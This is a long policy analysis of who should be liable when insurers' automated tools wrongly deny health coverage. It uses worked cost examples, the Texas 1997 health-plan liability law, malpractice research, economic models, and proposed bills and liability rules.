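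Suppose a doctor could read the full record before each denial for $100. Suppose also that 13 percent of denials are wrongful, as the federal inspector general estimated for 2019, that the doctor would catch half of them, and that each wrongful denial causes $10,000 of injury on average. The reading would prevent a wrongful denial 6.5 percent of the time, so P × L, the expected injury it prevents, is $650. An insurer that skips the $100 reading is negligent. It might argue that the burden also includes the $6,000 of care it would have to provide in each case the doctor caught, which adds $390 per denial. But the total of $490 is still less than $650, and the insurer already owed that care.

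The formula identifies the precautions worth taking, but several parties may be able to take them. The legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) recommends this test for AI because a court would only have to ask whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent the harm, without tracing how a black box produced its output.

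Judges can apply the same test and disagree. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who should warn of asbestos parts that someone else adds to pumps and turbines. The majority placed the duty on the equipment maker because it is often better placed to warn of dangers in the combined product. The dissent applied the same test and placed the duty on the parts maker.

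Whether the developer or the insurer should be liable for an automated denial depends on the safeguard. A developer can add a log or display a range of likely lengths of stay once for all its customers, while only the insurer can keep paying for care during an appeal. Making one of them liable for everything would work only if it could get the other to do its part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party with nothing to lose will invest too little in reducing it.

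Shavell also studied defendants too poor to pay, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Suppose a small vendor with $2 million in assets sells a program with a flaw that has a 10 percent chance of causing $20 million in injuries. A fix costs $500,000. The expected injury is $2 million, so the Hand formula requires the fix. But the vendor can lose at most its $2 million, so it expects to lose only $200,000 by leaving the flaw, which is less than the fix costs.

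Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the vendor had to insure against the full $20 million, its carrier would charge it about $2 million for the flaw and much less after the fix, provided the carrier could tell that the flaw was fixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to require the purchase because a firm gains nothing by insuring losses it would never pay. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem and some evidence that insurance mandates help. A mandate for AI tools would work only if carriers were willing to sell the coverage, and many are adding exclusions instead.

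A large health insurer has enough money to pay, but preemption can protect it in much the same way that poverty protects the vendor.

### What a wrongful denial is worth

The appeal figures in this example are close to the real ones for Medicare Advantage, but the $6,000 cost of care is invented. An insurer wrongly refuses care that would have cost it $6,000. Patients appeal 12 percent of such denials and win 80 percent of their appeals, so on average the insurer pays 0.12 × 0.80 × $6,000, or $576, and keeps $5,424.

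Suppose one wrongful denial in 20 leads to an injury as costly as the hip-fracture patient's $200,000 fall. The expected injury cost is then $10,000 per wrongful denial. Liability has to cost the insurer an average of at least $5,424 per wrongful denial, about 54 percent of the expected injury cost, to remove its gain.

The table shows results for different appeal rates, and its last column adds the $100 cost of having a doctor read each file. The doctor has to read 100 files, for $10,000, to catch 6.5 wrongful denials, so each one caught costs about $1,538 on top of the savings the insurer gives up.

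| Wrongful denials that patients appeal | Insurer pays back | Insurer keeps | Share of the injury it must bear to remove the gain | Share it must bear before the reading pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $576 | $5,424 | 54% | 70% |
| 25% | $1,200 | $4,800 | 48% | 63% |
| 50% | $2,400 | $3,600 | 36% | 51% |
| 100% | $4,800 | $1,200 | 12% | 27% |

Appeals alone never remove the gain, even if everyone appeals, because a fifth of appeals fail. But appeals and liability can partly replace each other. If half the patients appealed, the insurer would have to bear only 36 percent of the injury.

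Few insurers bear shares nearly this large. If one injured patient in ten sued and won full damages, the insurer would bear 10 percent of the harm, and courts would have to award 5.4 times the actual harm to remove the gain. For Medicare Advantage and most employer coverage, federal law keeps the share close to zero.

The same numbers can be used to work out when a program should send a case to a doctor. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points from the cost of human review and the reviewer's error rate. An insurer that bore the full cost of the injury would gain $4,576 from each wrongful denial the doctor caught, which is the $10,000 injury cost minus the $5,424 saved by denying care. Since the doctor catches half of wrongful denials, sending a case for review would save the insurer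 money on average whenever the chance that the denial is wrong exceeds about 4.4 percent. An insurer that bears none of the injury cost has no break-even point, because it pays for the review and loses the saving from every wrongful denial the doctor catches.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a formal model to show, more generally, that firms deploying AI check it too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of its errors. In the example, liability of 54 percent removes the profit from a wrongful denial, but the insurer would still skip some safeguards that are worth their cost.

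### Why buyers may not demand accuracy

In most markets, a seller of faulty goods loses customers. The argument that this will not happen with gatekeeping software has six steps.

1. The insurer chooses and pays for the software, and the patient does neither.
2. When the software wrongly refuses care, the insurer saves money. When a drug fails, the patient who bought it gets no better, and the failure does not enrich her.
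3. Few patients appeal, so the insurer keeps most of the savings.
4. The patient suffers the injury, and federal law often prevents her from recovering the loss from the insurer.
5. People choosing a health plan cannot tell how accurate its software is.
6. Insurers will therefore not pay a vendor extra for a program that makes fewer wrongful denials, and vendors have no commercial reason to build one.

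Insurers have a strong financial reason to buy software that makes fewer wrongful approvals, since they pay for those. A vendor can therefore advertise real improvements in accuracy that come from reducing wrongful approvals, while wrongful denials remain as common as before.

Insurers also do not always profit from wrongful refusals. The hip-fracture patient's fall would put her back in the hospital, and her Medicare Advantage plan would have to pay the bill if she were still a member. If the bill were $30,000, a one-in-20 chance of paying it would reduce the insurer's average gain by $1,500, from $5,424 to $3,924. This restraint works best when the injury soon follows the refusal. A plan that refuses a scan may never pay to treat the cancer the scan would have found, because the patient may have joined another plan by then.

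Who keeps the saving also depends on who pays the claims. When an employer pays its workers' claims itself, the employer keeps the $6,000, and the insurer gains only if its fee or its reputation with employers depends on low costs. The argument is strongest in the WISeR trial in traditional Medicare, where the reviewing companies earn a share of the savings.

The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relies on nH Predict because so few patients appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The company calls the allegations unfounded.

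### What already restrains insurers

With the numbers in the example, an insurer with no liability would profit from refusing every request. Real insurers don't do this, and those in Medicare Advantage approved about 92 percent of requests in full in 2024. The example leaves out that most requests are plainly justified, that reviewers have professional duties, and that insurers face several other pressures.

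Reputation also puts pressure on insurers, because one that denies too much care may lose members, employers and the doctors in its network. But patients can't punish an insurer for wrongful denials they don't know about, and Randall Rentsch says he learned only years later how Cigna used PxDx. Doctors see more denials than patients do and can leave an insurer's network over them, so they are probably the better source of pressure.

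Regulators can order an insurer to change a practice for everyone, which a damages award cannot do. Fines are a weaker tool because regulators see few individual denials. If a regulator found one wrongful denial in 20, it would have to fine the insurer about $108,000 for each one it found to remove the $5,424 gain per denial. Sharkey argues that lawsuits and regulation work better together because lawsuits reveal information about new risks that regulators can then use. The documents that UnitedHealth had to produce in *Lokken* could provide such information if the court makes them public.

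Insurers spend staff time on appeals, in addition to paying for care when patients win, but this barely changes the example. If patients appealed 12 percent of wrongful denials, each appeal would have to cost the insurer $45,200 to cancel its gain.

A better objection is that it may not matter much whom the law holds liable, because an insurer that is liable for its program's errors can use its contract to demand a safer program or an indemnity from the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because the firms will pay higher fees for a safer model. Making the developer liable as well produces a similar result, since it can pass the cost on through its fees.

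The objection holds only if somebody is liable. In Tsoy's model, a firm's cost per unit is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of safety training data, b measures what errors cost the firm, and β measures how quickly errors fall as n grows. The firm's preferred n is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A is the effect of costs on its profits and λ is the price of a unit of data. If β is 1, the preferred n is the square root of bA/λ, so making errors four times as costly doubles the safety data. If errors cost the firm nothing, b is zero and it buys no data. The developer also stops investing, because no customer will pay it for safety. An insurer is close to this case if federal law protects it from damages and its errors cost it little in other ways.

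In Tsoy's analysis, a developer may invest too little in its model even with liability, because its work makes every customer's product safer but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises that investment, though a very strict one can drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce such standards perfectly, which is optimistic for software that an insurer runs on private medical records.

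The last objection is that liability makes insurers approve unnecessary care, which raises premiums and exposes patients to its risks. In the example, this could happen if damages were too high. An insurer that bore the full $10,000 would approve any $6,000 request with more than a 57 percent chance of being valid. If courts doubled the damages, the threshold would fall to 29 percent, and many of the requests it approved would be invalid. This is a good reason to match damages to the injury and to be cautious about awards several times larger. It doesn't support leaving insurers with almost no liability, because the insurer in the example would then lose money on every request it approved.

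### Texas after 1997

Texas partly tested how liability affects insurers when it let patients sue their health plans for failing to use ordinary care. KFF's *Managed Care Plan Liability* describes it as the first state to define by statute a specific standard of liability for health plans' decisions. The same law created independent reviews of denials. Insurers predicted many more lawsuits and higher premiums.

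After two years, Texas patients had filed fewer than six suits rather than the expected flood, and premiums for most plans were flat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Is the State of the Art for Law on Patients’ Rights*. Only 567 of the 10 million Texans in employer plans had appealed. Rose Ann Reeser, a senior state insurance official, thought one reason was that plans were "making decisions more carefully because they know there is this process."

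Texas patients had filed 17 suits by July 2001, and reviewers had decided 1,349 cases, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Texas, Others Tackle Managed Care Complaints Via Appeals, Not Lawsuits* (2001). The reviewers sided with the patient in 50 percent of cases, with the insurer in 42 percent, and partly with each in the rest. Connie Barron, who defended the law allowing such suits, said the right to sue was necessary to make plans send patients to the reviewers. She said nearly all the suits came from patients who had not used the review, in some cases because their plan had not made it available.

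Frogue (2000), in *Why the Texas HMO Liability Law Is Not a Proven Model*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from the small number of suits. Insurers had challenged the law in federal court as soon as it passed, and until March 1999 lawyers did not know which court should hear a case. By March 2000 no case had reached a jury. Frogue was writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation to oppose a similar federal law, but his point is sound. Four years later, *Davila* ended most of these suits, so insurers faced the threat only briefly.

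Opinions differed on whether plans changed their decisions. Representatives of the Texas plans blamed the law for higher costs, and one official told Managed Care's *State Initiatives* that medical directors had become more likely to approve requests, which raised premiums and the use of care. The official and Reeser agreed on the direction of the change but not on whether it was an improvement. Nobody seems to have compared random samples of denials from before and after 1997, which would have shown whether wrongful denials fell.

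The Texas law also gave patients the right to sue and the right to a review at the same time, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Maryland, a rough comparison, created a review system without a right to sue, and patients there also won about half of their cases. But that win rate is little evidence of how carefully insurers decided the requests of patients who didn't appeal.

### What malpractice law has done to hospitals

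Researchers have studied liability for doctors and hospitals much more closely, with mixed results. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found that most studies showed no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as patient safety, adherence to good practice and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in some analyses.

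Later evidence gives more support to the idea that liability deters harm. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared changes in hospitals in five states that capped damages for pain and distress in the 2000s with changes in hospitals elsewhere, and found that preventable injuries became more common after the caps. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) had found no comparable decline in quality after caps, but did find signs that treatment improved when states raised the standard of care the law expected of doctors.

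If Frakes and Jena are right, a clear standard may influence medical care more than the size of an award. For automated denials, requiring a reviewer to read the therapist's notes would then change more than raising damages for careless review. But insurers may respond to money more than doctors do. A doctor has malpractice insurance and usually gains nothing from an error, while a health insurer saves money on each wrongful denial and can change thousands of decisions by adjusting one setting. Caps on damages also only reduce existing liability, so the studies do not show what would happen if insurers that now face almost no liability had to pay for injuries.

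### Who should be liable in theory

Several recent mathematical models of incentives address whether the developer or the user of an AI system should pay for its errors, and their results depend on their assumptions.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) contains the model closest to a coverage denial. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one that brings a profit but may do greater harm to someone else. An AI gives advice that is reliable with probability p and otherwise a coin toss, so it is right with probability (1 + p)/2. If p is 80 percent, the advice is right 90 percent of the time. The developer can pay to raise p, and the user can pay to check the advice, which reveals some of the errors. In a coverage decision, the risky action would be the denial and the profit would be the $6,000.

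Making the user liable gives them the right incentives to check the advice and avoid the risky action. But the developer is then not liable, so it does not invest in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the user should be liable only if liability leads them to check. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, the developer should be liable.

By this reasoning, insurers should be liable for current denial tools if liability would make their reviewers read the files. If reviewers would still sign denials without reading the files, it is better to hold the developer liable. However, in the model, a more accurate tool can be worse overall if it leads users to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile, and the developer can invest less in accuracy when users get better at checking.

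*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) examines a case in which the law makes doctors liable for using a tool that works worse for a disadvantaged group of patients. As liability rises from a low level, doctors at first use the tool less for those patients, and the developer doesn't spend more on making it accurate for them. At higher levels of liability, the developer does spend more, and doctors then use the tool more again.

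Liability might affect patients differently when a tool is used for denials. A doctor who stops consulting a good diagnostic tool may miss something. But if an insurer were liable for a prediction tool's errors on patients who live alone, and so stopped using it for them, a nurse would have to assess them instead, and they might be better off. The developer would still have no reason to fix the tool until the insurer's losses were large enough to affect what it would pay for it.

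The models lead to different liability rules. Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, find two efficient arrangements. One makes AI producers strictly liable and users liable only for fault, while the other places all medical liability on the doctor. Either kind of arrangement could apply to an insurer's program only if the patient could sue someone for damages, which she often can't.

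### Suits by investors

Shareholders can sue in cases where patients cannot. Two pension funds and a Pennsylvania transit authority brought a class action against CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, and some of its executives. In BFA's *Amended Consolidated Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that CVS used prior authorization and AI to deny claims improperly, and told investors that its profits came from ordinary business strengths.

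In August 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed some of the investors' claims against CVS but allowed others over "actionable half-truths" about the effects of the company's AI, Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports. According to BFA (2026), the investors' law firm, she wrote that prior authorization and automated reviews had produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings" that CVS did not name among the main causes of its success. The case is at an early stage, and the savings would include correct denials.

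The investor suit against CVS supports the claim that insurers can profit from refusing care, but it gives CVS little reason to refuse less. Investors complain that the company hid the source of its profits, so it could avoid the next suit by disclosing how much its reviews save. Damages would go to shareholders, some of whom may have gained from the denials while the share price was high. Not every investor suit against a health insurer concerns software, and one against UnitedHealth is mainly about how the company billed Medicare Advantage, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth execs deny securities fraud, blame 'parroted bad news'*.

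The CVS case could still help patients indirectly. It has moved to discovery, so the investors can demand internal documents on how much the automated reviews saved and by what means. If those documents become public, regulators and patients' lawyers could learn whether the company knew that some of the savings came from denying care it owed.

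## Six allocations of liability compared

Most proposals for deciding who should pay for an injury caused by an automated denial are versions of six rules.

1. The doctor who signs a denial pays if signing it was careless, and so does a treating doctor who carelessly accepts it without protest.
2. The insurer pays for every wrongful denial that software helped to make, and cannot pass that duty to a contractor.
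3. The developer pays if a defect in its software led to the denial, even if it took every care.
4. The insurer and the developer are each liable for the whole loss, and either can recover the other's share.
5. A regulator fines the companies, or a no-fault fund pays the patient, and she does not sue.
6. A company that passes an audit against set standards is safe from suit.

The table assumes that the hip-fracture patient has proved that the denial was wrongful and caused her $200,000 fall. It also assumes that federal law does not block her claim, although it does block such claims under Medicare Advantage and most employer coverage. "Useless care" means care that she does not need and the plan does not owe.

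| Who is liable | Who pays her | Safeguards the rule rewards | If the developer is insolvent or the insurer's subsidiary | Pressure to approve useless care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | The doctor's malpractice carrier, or the reviewer's employer | Reading the record and protesting in writing | No difference, since the developer owes nothing | Strong for a reviewer who pays personally |
| Insurer | The insurer, in full | Any that cost less than the injuries they prevent | The insurer still pays in full | Moderate, but strong where an employer pays for the care |
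| Developer | The developer, if she proves a defect | Better design, and programs that abstain | If insolvent, she collects little; if a subsidiary, she may reach only its assets | Weak, since the insurer can still deny by hand |
| Insurer and developer jointly | Either one, in full | The same as for the insurer, with each company pressing the other | The insurer pays in full | About the same as for the insurer |
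| Nobody; a regulator fines them | Usually nobody | Prompt answers, complete letters, a fair procedure | The insurer still owes the fine | Weak if correct denials carry no fine |
| Nobody; a fund pays | The fund | Few, unless careless insurers pay in more | The fund still pays | Depends on how insurers pay in |
| Nobody who passes an audit | Nobody, if the insurer passed | Whatever the auditors measure | She may have no one to sue | Weak |

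### Liability on doctors

The argument for holding the signing doctor liable is that the doctor can stop a wrongful denial by refusing to sign it. Several laws and bills already make that doctor easier to find. In Arizona, a denial for lack of medical necessity must come in writing from a medical director with an active, unrestricted Arizona license, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary. The Texas Legislature considered a bill that, as introduced, would also have disqualified doctors licensed only for administrative medicine.

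In July 2026, two doctors in Congress, the Democrat Herb Conaway and the Republican Gregory Murphy, introduced a bill on AI-assisted denials in Medicare Advantage. It would require a physician to approve each denial and attest to having used independent medical judgment (Office of Congressman Herb Conaway, *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials*, 2026). The patient would receive the physician's national identifier, and the treating provider would receive a copy of the attestation (PolicyRisk, *Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act*). Another bipartisan bill, the Doctors Not AI Act, would require a licensed professional to make any finding that care is not medically necessary (Office of Congressman Barrett, *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials*, 2026).

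The sponsors do not mention damages, but a signed attestation would be useful evidence for a medical board or a jury. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the United States, strongly supports the Conaway bill. Most of its members would bear little of the burden, which falls on insurers' doctors rather than the doctors who request care.

Software companies also gain when responsibility rests with a doctor. The law firm Hogan Lovells recommends making clear that an AI tool only assists a doctor's judgment. Its article *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the court held that the developer of heart-disease software owed no duty of care in interpreting scans or making diagnoses, because the software's license left the clinic responsible for both.

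Personal liability would be too large for most reviewers to bear. Suppose 13 percent of the denials a reviewer signs are wrongful, and each wrongful denial causes $10,000 of injury on average. Even if courts found the reviewer careless in only one wrongful denial in ten, each signature would cost $130 on average, or $6,240 a day for a doctor who signs 48 denials. Nobody would take the job unless the insurer promised to cover these losses, which would make the rule work like liability on the insurer. If the insurer instead hired a review contractor with few assets and made no such promise, the patient could collect only from the doctor's malpractice policy, if it applied.

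A reviewer who had to pay personally for wrongful denials would gain nothing from a correct denial, so the safest course would be to approve every request. The insurer could respond by scoring reviewers on how much they refuse. Reviewers would then be in the same position as the care coordinators scored against nH Predict, but they would also be liable.

The rule gives treating doctors a reason to protest in writing. *Ban Prior Authorization* (Garden-Monheit and Freer, 2026) reports that doctors and their staff already spend 13 hours a week on about 40 requests per doctor, or 20 minutes each. The brief was written for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Nearly 60 percent of doctors do not expect an appeal to succeed, because of past experience. The threat of a lawsuit would produce more protests, but some would come from doctors who privately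 agreed with the insurer and wanted a record in the chart.

### Liability on the insurer

The closest model for insurer liability is a proposal about hospitals. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose that a hospital should be broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system, a rule called enterprise liability. One reason is that a medical AI system can perform well in one place and badly in another, which makes older doctrines hard to apply. The hospital would be liable only if it has the information it needs to adapt and monitor the system. If the developer keeps that information secret, the developer becomes liable instead.

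An insurer fits this role at least as well as a hospital. It chooses the software, holds the claims records, and can compare the program's predictions with what happened to thousands of patients. It also keeps the money when the program wrongly refuses care. If insurers could not delegate this duty, the family in *Martin* could have recovered from PacifiCare for the medical group's carelessness.

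The exception for secrecy works less well here. An insurer could agree to a contract that hid the model's workings and then use its own ignorance as a defense. A better rule would keep the insurer liable to the patient and let it recover from the vendor that withheld the information.

A rule limited to automated denials would also be easy to avoid. An insurer could switch off the software and have clerks apply the same 16-day cut-off by hand. A rule covering every wrongful denial would prevent this, and the patient would not have to prove what the software did.

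Insurers' main argument against losing the power to refuse care is cost. A 2023 report for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimated that ending prior authorization would raise premiums by 3.3 to 4.8 percent, or $43 billion to $63 billion a year. Garden-Monheit and Freer object that the report left out savings on paperwork and assumed that patients who were refused one treatment did not get another. Either way, insurer liability should cost far less than the estimate, because a liable insurer could still refuse unneeded care. In the $6,000 example, an insurer that bore the full cost of the injury would still refuse requests that were probably invalid.

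The cost argument is stronger for employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. About two-thirds of covered workers are in such plans, according to Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible*. The company that runs the plan would bear the $10,000 average injury from a wrongful denial but save none of the $6,000 by refusing, so it would approve nearly everything. The employer could correct this by agreeing to reimburse the company for damages, since it would then weigh both costs. But many employers would probably resist, and the Texas and California statutes exempt them from liability.

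### Strict liability on the developer

The main reason for making the developer strictly liable is that it can fix a flaw once for every insurer that uses its program. The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive would both impose strict liability on developers, in different ways.

Sharkey adds that lawsuits are most useful while regulators still don't know enough to write good rules. Lawsuits can push companies to try different precautions until regulators are ready to set uniform standards. Her example is fracking when it was new and nobody knew how much it endangered groundwater. Coverage software is at a similar stage, since there is no published figure for how often it contributes to wrongful denials.

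Developers do worry about such suits. In 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations, Google's lawyer told the justices that she was worried about products liability claims, not defamation.

But the developer cannot order more days of nursing care. It also can't easily test how its tool performs on each insurer's members, which is the problem of place that Price and Cohen describe. If only the developer were liable, the insurer would keep its $5,424 gain from each wrongful denial in the example. If the developer made its program more cautious, or raised its price to cover damages, the insurer could switch to a harsher rival or to manual review. Developer liability works best when the insurer has no easy substitute for the tool.

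Patients fare worst when the developer is insolvent. If 100 patients each had a $200,000 claim against a developer with $2 million and no liability insurance, each would collect at most $20,000. The AI LEAD Act would reduce this problem, because a court would have to dismiss the insurer from the suit only if the developer could pay.

An insurer that owned the developer might keep the program in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts normally treat a parent company and its subsidiary as separate, so to recover from the insurer, the patient would have to sue it for its own conduct or persuade a judge to ignore the separation.

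### Insurer and developer as one enterprise

A patient who sues both companies may find that each blames the other and neither will explain the software. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) addresses a similar problem in hospitals by proposing that doctors, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI be treated as a common enterprise that is strictly liable. The patient would need only one legal theory and would not have to show which member made the mistake.

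The article argues that AI is too complex, opaque and unpredictable for negligence or products liability, which focus on one party's failing. It also argues that holding the whole group strictly liable would give every member a strong incentive to be careful. *Frontiers of MedTech* (2025) also examines common enterprise liability for medical systems that are opaque or that change as they are used.

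To apply to denials, the idea needs to leave the treating doctor out of the enterprise. In a hospital, the doctor, the hospital and the software are all meant to help the patient. In a coverage dispute, the doctor requested the care and the other parties refused it, so it would be unfair to include the doctor in their enterprise. The insurer, the developer and any review contractor are better candidates for membership because they decide claims together and earn money from doing so.

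The hip-fracture patient could then collect the whole $200,000 from either company. If the developer's fair share were 40 percent, the insurer would pay her and recover $80,000 from the developer. If the developer were insolvent, the insurer would lose that $80,000, though the loss would stay within one corporate group if the developer were the insurer's subsidiary. Any dispute about the shares would be between the two companies, which have the contract and the logs, and would no longer delay her payment.

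This rule also gives each company a reason to watch the other. A vendor that might have to pay for harm caused by an insurer's careless reviewers could refuse to sell to insurers whose reviewers never open a file. An insurer could insist that the vendor's program show a range of likely lengths of stay.

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that strict enterprise liability stretches tort law beyond its proper bounds to deter and compensate. Civil recourse theory holds that tort law exists to let a person who has been wronged hold the wrongdoer to account, and that a vendor that took every care has not wronged anyone.

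Contribution partly answers this objection. A court could set a careful vendor's share at zero, so the vendor would lose money only if the insurer could not pay, and large insurers usually can pay.

The objection is harder to answer when federal law protects the insurer but not the vendor, because the vendor would then owe the full $200,000 for a decision that was mostly the insurer's, with no right to recover any of it. A legislature that adopts joint liability should either also remove the insurer's protection or limit the vendor's liability to its own share.

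### Fines and funds

Some recent bills would punish insurers without giving patients a new right to damages. House Democrats introduced four bills on employer plans on July 16, 2026 (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, *Education and Workforce Democratic Members Introduce Bills to Protect Workers*, 2026). Three would help workers contest denials, fund law-school clinics that do the same, and make plans disclose their denial rates and use of AI. The fourth, Representative Summer Lee's bill, would let the Labor Department fine companies that break claims and appeals rules.

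One of the two kinds of fine in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Consumer Appeal Rights Enforcement Act* (2026) applies to a plan whose claims procedure breaks the law or the plan's own terms, on paper or in practice. The maximum is $1,000 per member per year, or $10 million a year for a plan with 10,000 members. It can triple if the problem remains 90 days after the department's warning. If a plan's documents promised that a doctor would read each file but the doctors signed in batches, the department could argue that the procedure failed in practice.

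The other fine is for mistakes in a single case, such as a late decision, an incomplete letter or a failure to hand over information. It can reach $1,000 a day from the date the patient notifies both the plan and the Labor Department. Suppose the hip-fracture patient had employer coverage and her insurer was late in deciding an urgent appeal. Each day of delay would save the insurer $500 in nursing care, less than the maximum daily fine. But she fell three days after her coverage ended, so the fine could hardly exceed $3,000, and the government would keep it. An insurer that followed the proper procedure but made a wrong medical judgment would not be fined.

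Of these proposals, Lee's bill also comes closest to joint liability. Anyone other than the plan who "materially causes" a violation would be jointly and severally liable for the fine. That could include a software vendor whose letter-writing program left out a patient's right to appeal.

A fine that depends on patients' complaints will miss many violations. Garden-Monheit writes that UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for her father's specialized rehabilitation after he lost a leg. He feared retaliation, so he would not let her tell the story publicly while he still needed the company to pay for his cancer treatment.

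The Patient Refunds for Bad Denials Act, which Representatives Pat Ryan and Angie Craig introduced in April, would make insurers that denied more than 25 percent of claims in a year pay penalties directly to the affected patients, according to States News Service's *Representatives Pat Ryan, Angie Craig Introduce Legislation to Hold Health Insurance Companies* (2026). Denials that federal auditors found correct, because of fraud or a lack of medical necessity, would not count toward the 25 percent, CongressDocket explains. This exclusion protects insurers that refuse useless care. But an insurer that refused a fifth of all claims would owe nothing even if every refusal was wrong, unless the health secretary set a lower threshold.

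People's Action, a group that campaigns for patients, wants to fine insurers when outside reviewers overturn their denials at a high rate, and to spend the money on enforcement and on caseworkers for people who are denied care. An insurer could avoid these fines by approving care just before a case reached the outside reviewer. That would help patients who pressed their appeals but not the many who never appealed.

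A no-fault fund would pay patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States already has one for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. In Medicare Advantage, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. If 13 percent of those denials were wrongful, and one wrongful denial in 20 caused $200,000 of harm, a fund would need about $5.3 billion a year. The one-in-20 rate is invented, so the total is only an illustration.

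How insurers pay into the fund matters more than its size. If they paid a flat charge of about $170 per member, a careless insurer would pay no more than a careful one. Regulators could instead audit a random sample of each insurer's denials, estimate its total number of wrongful denials, and charge $10,000 for each one. The insurer would then face about the same cost as under full liability, and patients would not need to sue. This system would depend on frequent audits by doctors whom insurers did not choose. Patients would also probably give up some of their damages for pain, as injured workers do under workers' compensation.

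### A safe harbor for audited insurers

A safe harbor protects a company that has met a set standard. The strongest form gives immunity from suit, as the FDA's most rigorous approval does for most claims against device makers. In a weaker form, a court presumes the company was careful unless the patient proves otherwise. Companies like safe harbors because they can find out what the law requires in advance, rather than from a jury after someone is hurt.

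Insurance regulators are developing tests that a safe harbor could use. Nearly 30 states have adopted some version of the NAIC's model bulletin on governing AI, and 12 have been trying out its AI Systems Evaluation Tool since March 2026, according to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*. The NAIC planned to offer the tool nationwide later in the year. These measures help regulators examine insurers but don't protect insurers from patients' lawsuits.

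A program can pass an audit and still be dangerous for some patients. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 900 from people who live with someone and 100 from people who live alone. If 27 denials in the first group and 33 in the second are wrongful, the overall error rate is 6 percent, which would pass a 10 percent standard. But a third of the denials to people living alone are wrong. If the hip-fracture patient lived alone, immunity would leave her with no compensation for a mistake the insurer could easily have found.

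Small audits are also unreliable. If auditors find five wrongful denials in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. If they find 50 in a sample of 1,000, the range narrows to about 4 to 7 percent. At $100 a file, the larger audit would cost $100,000, which is little for a big insurer.

Whoever writes the standard for a safe harbor also decides how many companies can meet it, and insurers writing one for their own protection would have every reason to make it easy. Texas has a safe harbor for doctors rather than insurers. Its 2021 "gold card" law is supposed to exempt doctors from prior authorization if insurers nearly always approve their requests. Only 3 percent of Texas clinicians qualify, which Garden-Monheit and Freer blame on insurers' onerous requirements.

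A weaker safe harbor makes more sense. An insurer that passed a large random audit, with separate results for groups such as people living alone, could be protected from punitive damages but would still have to pay for the injuries it caused, including the $200,000 owed to the patient. That protection would give it a reason to invite the audit.

### Ending prior authorization instead

Several patient and consumer groups want to get rid of most prior authorization, which would leave fewer denials to sue over. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes to "ban and replace" it in *A Patients' Bill of Rights To Lower Health Care Costs*. Garden-Monheit and Freer would allow it only where regulators had documented a pattern of fraud, overprescribing or high risk. An independent reviewer, whose pay did not depend on the result, would have to speak to the patient's doctor before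 refusing a request. Software could approve requests but not deny them, and a missed deadline would count as approval.

In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the Center for Health & Democracy, 71 percent supported banning private insurers from using prior authorization. Madley (2026) reports in *The New Congress Needs Health Care Solutions* that the center has also proposed automatic approval after a missed deadline and an end to using AI "to throttle care". The center also recommends the Break Up Big Medicine Act, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley's bill to stop one company from owning both an insurer and a medical provider. Garden-Monheit and Freer go further and would bar insurers from owning the companies that review coverage requests for them, such as naviHealth.

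Insurers say prior authorization keeps care safe, effective and affordable, and they prefer voluntary change. In June 2025 the largest insurers pledged to require it for fewer services. Their trade associations later reported an 11 percent reduction but did not publish the supporting data. UnitedHealthcare dropped the requirement for 231 procedures out of more than 11,000 billable services.

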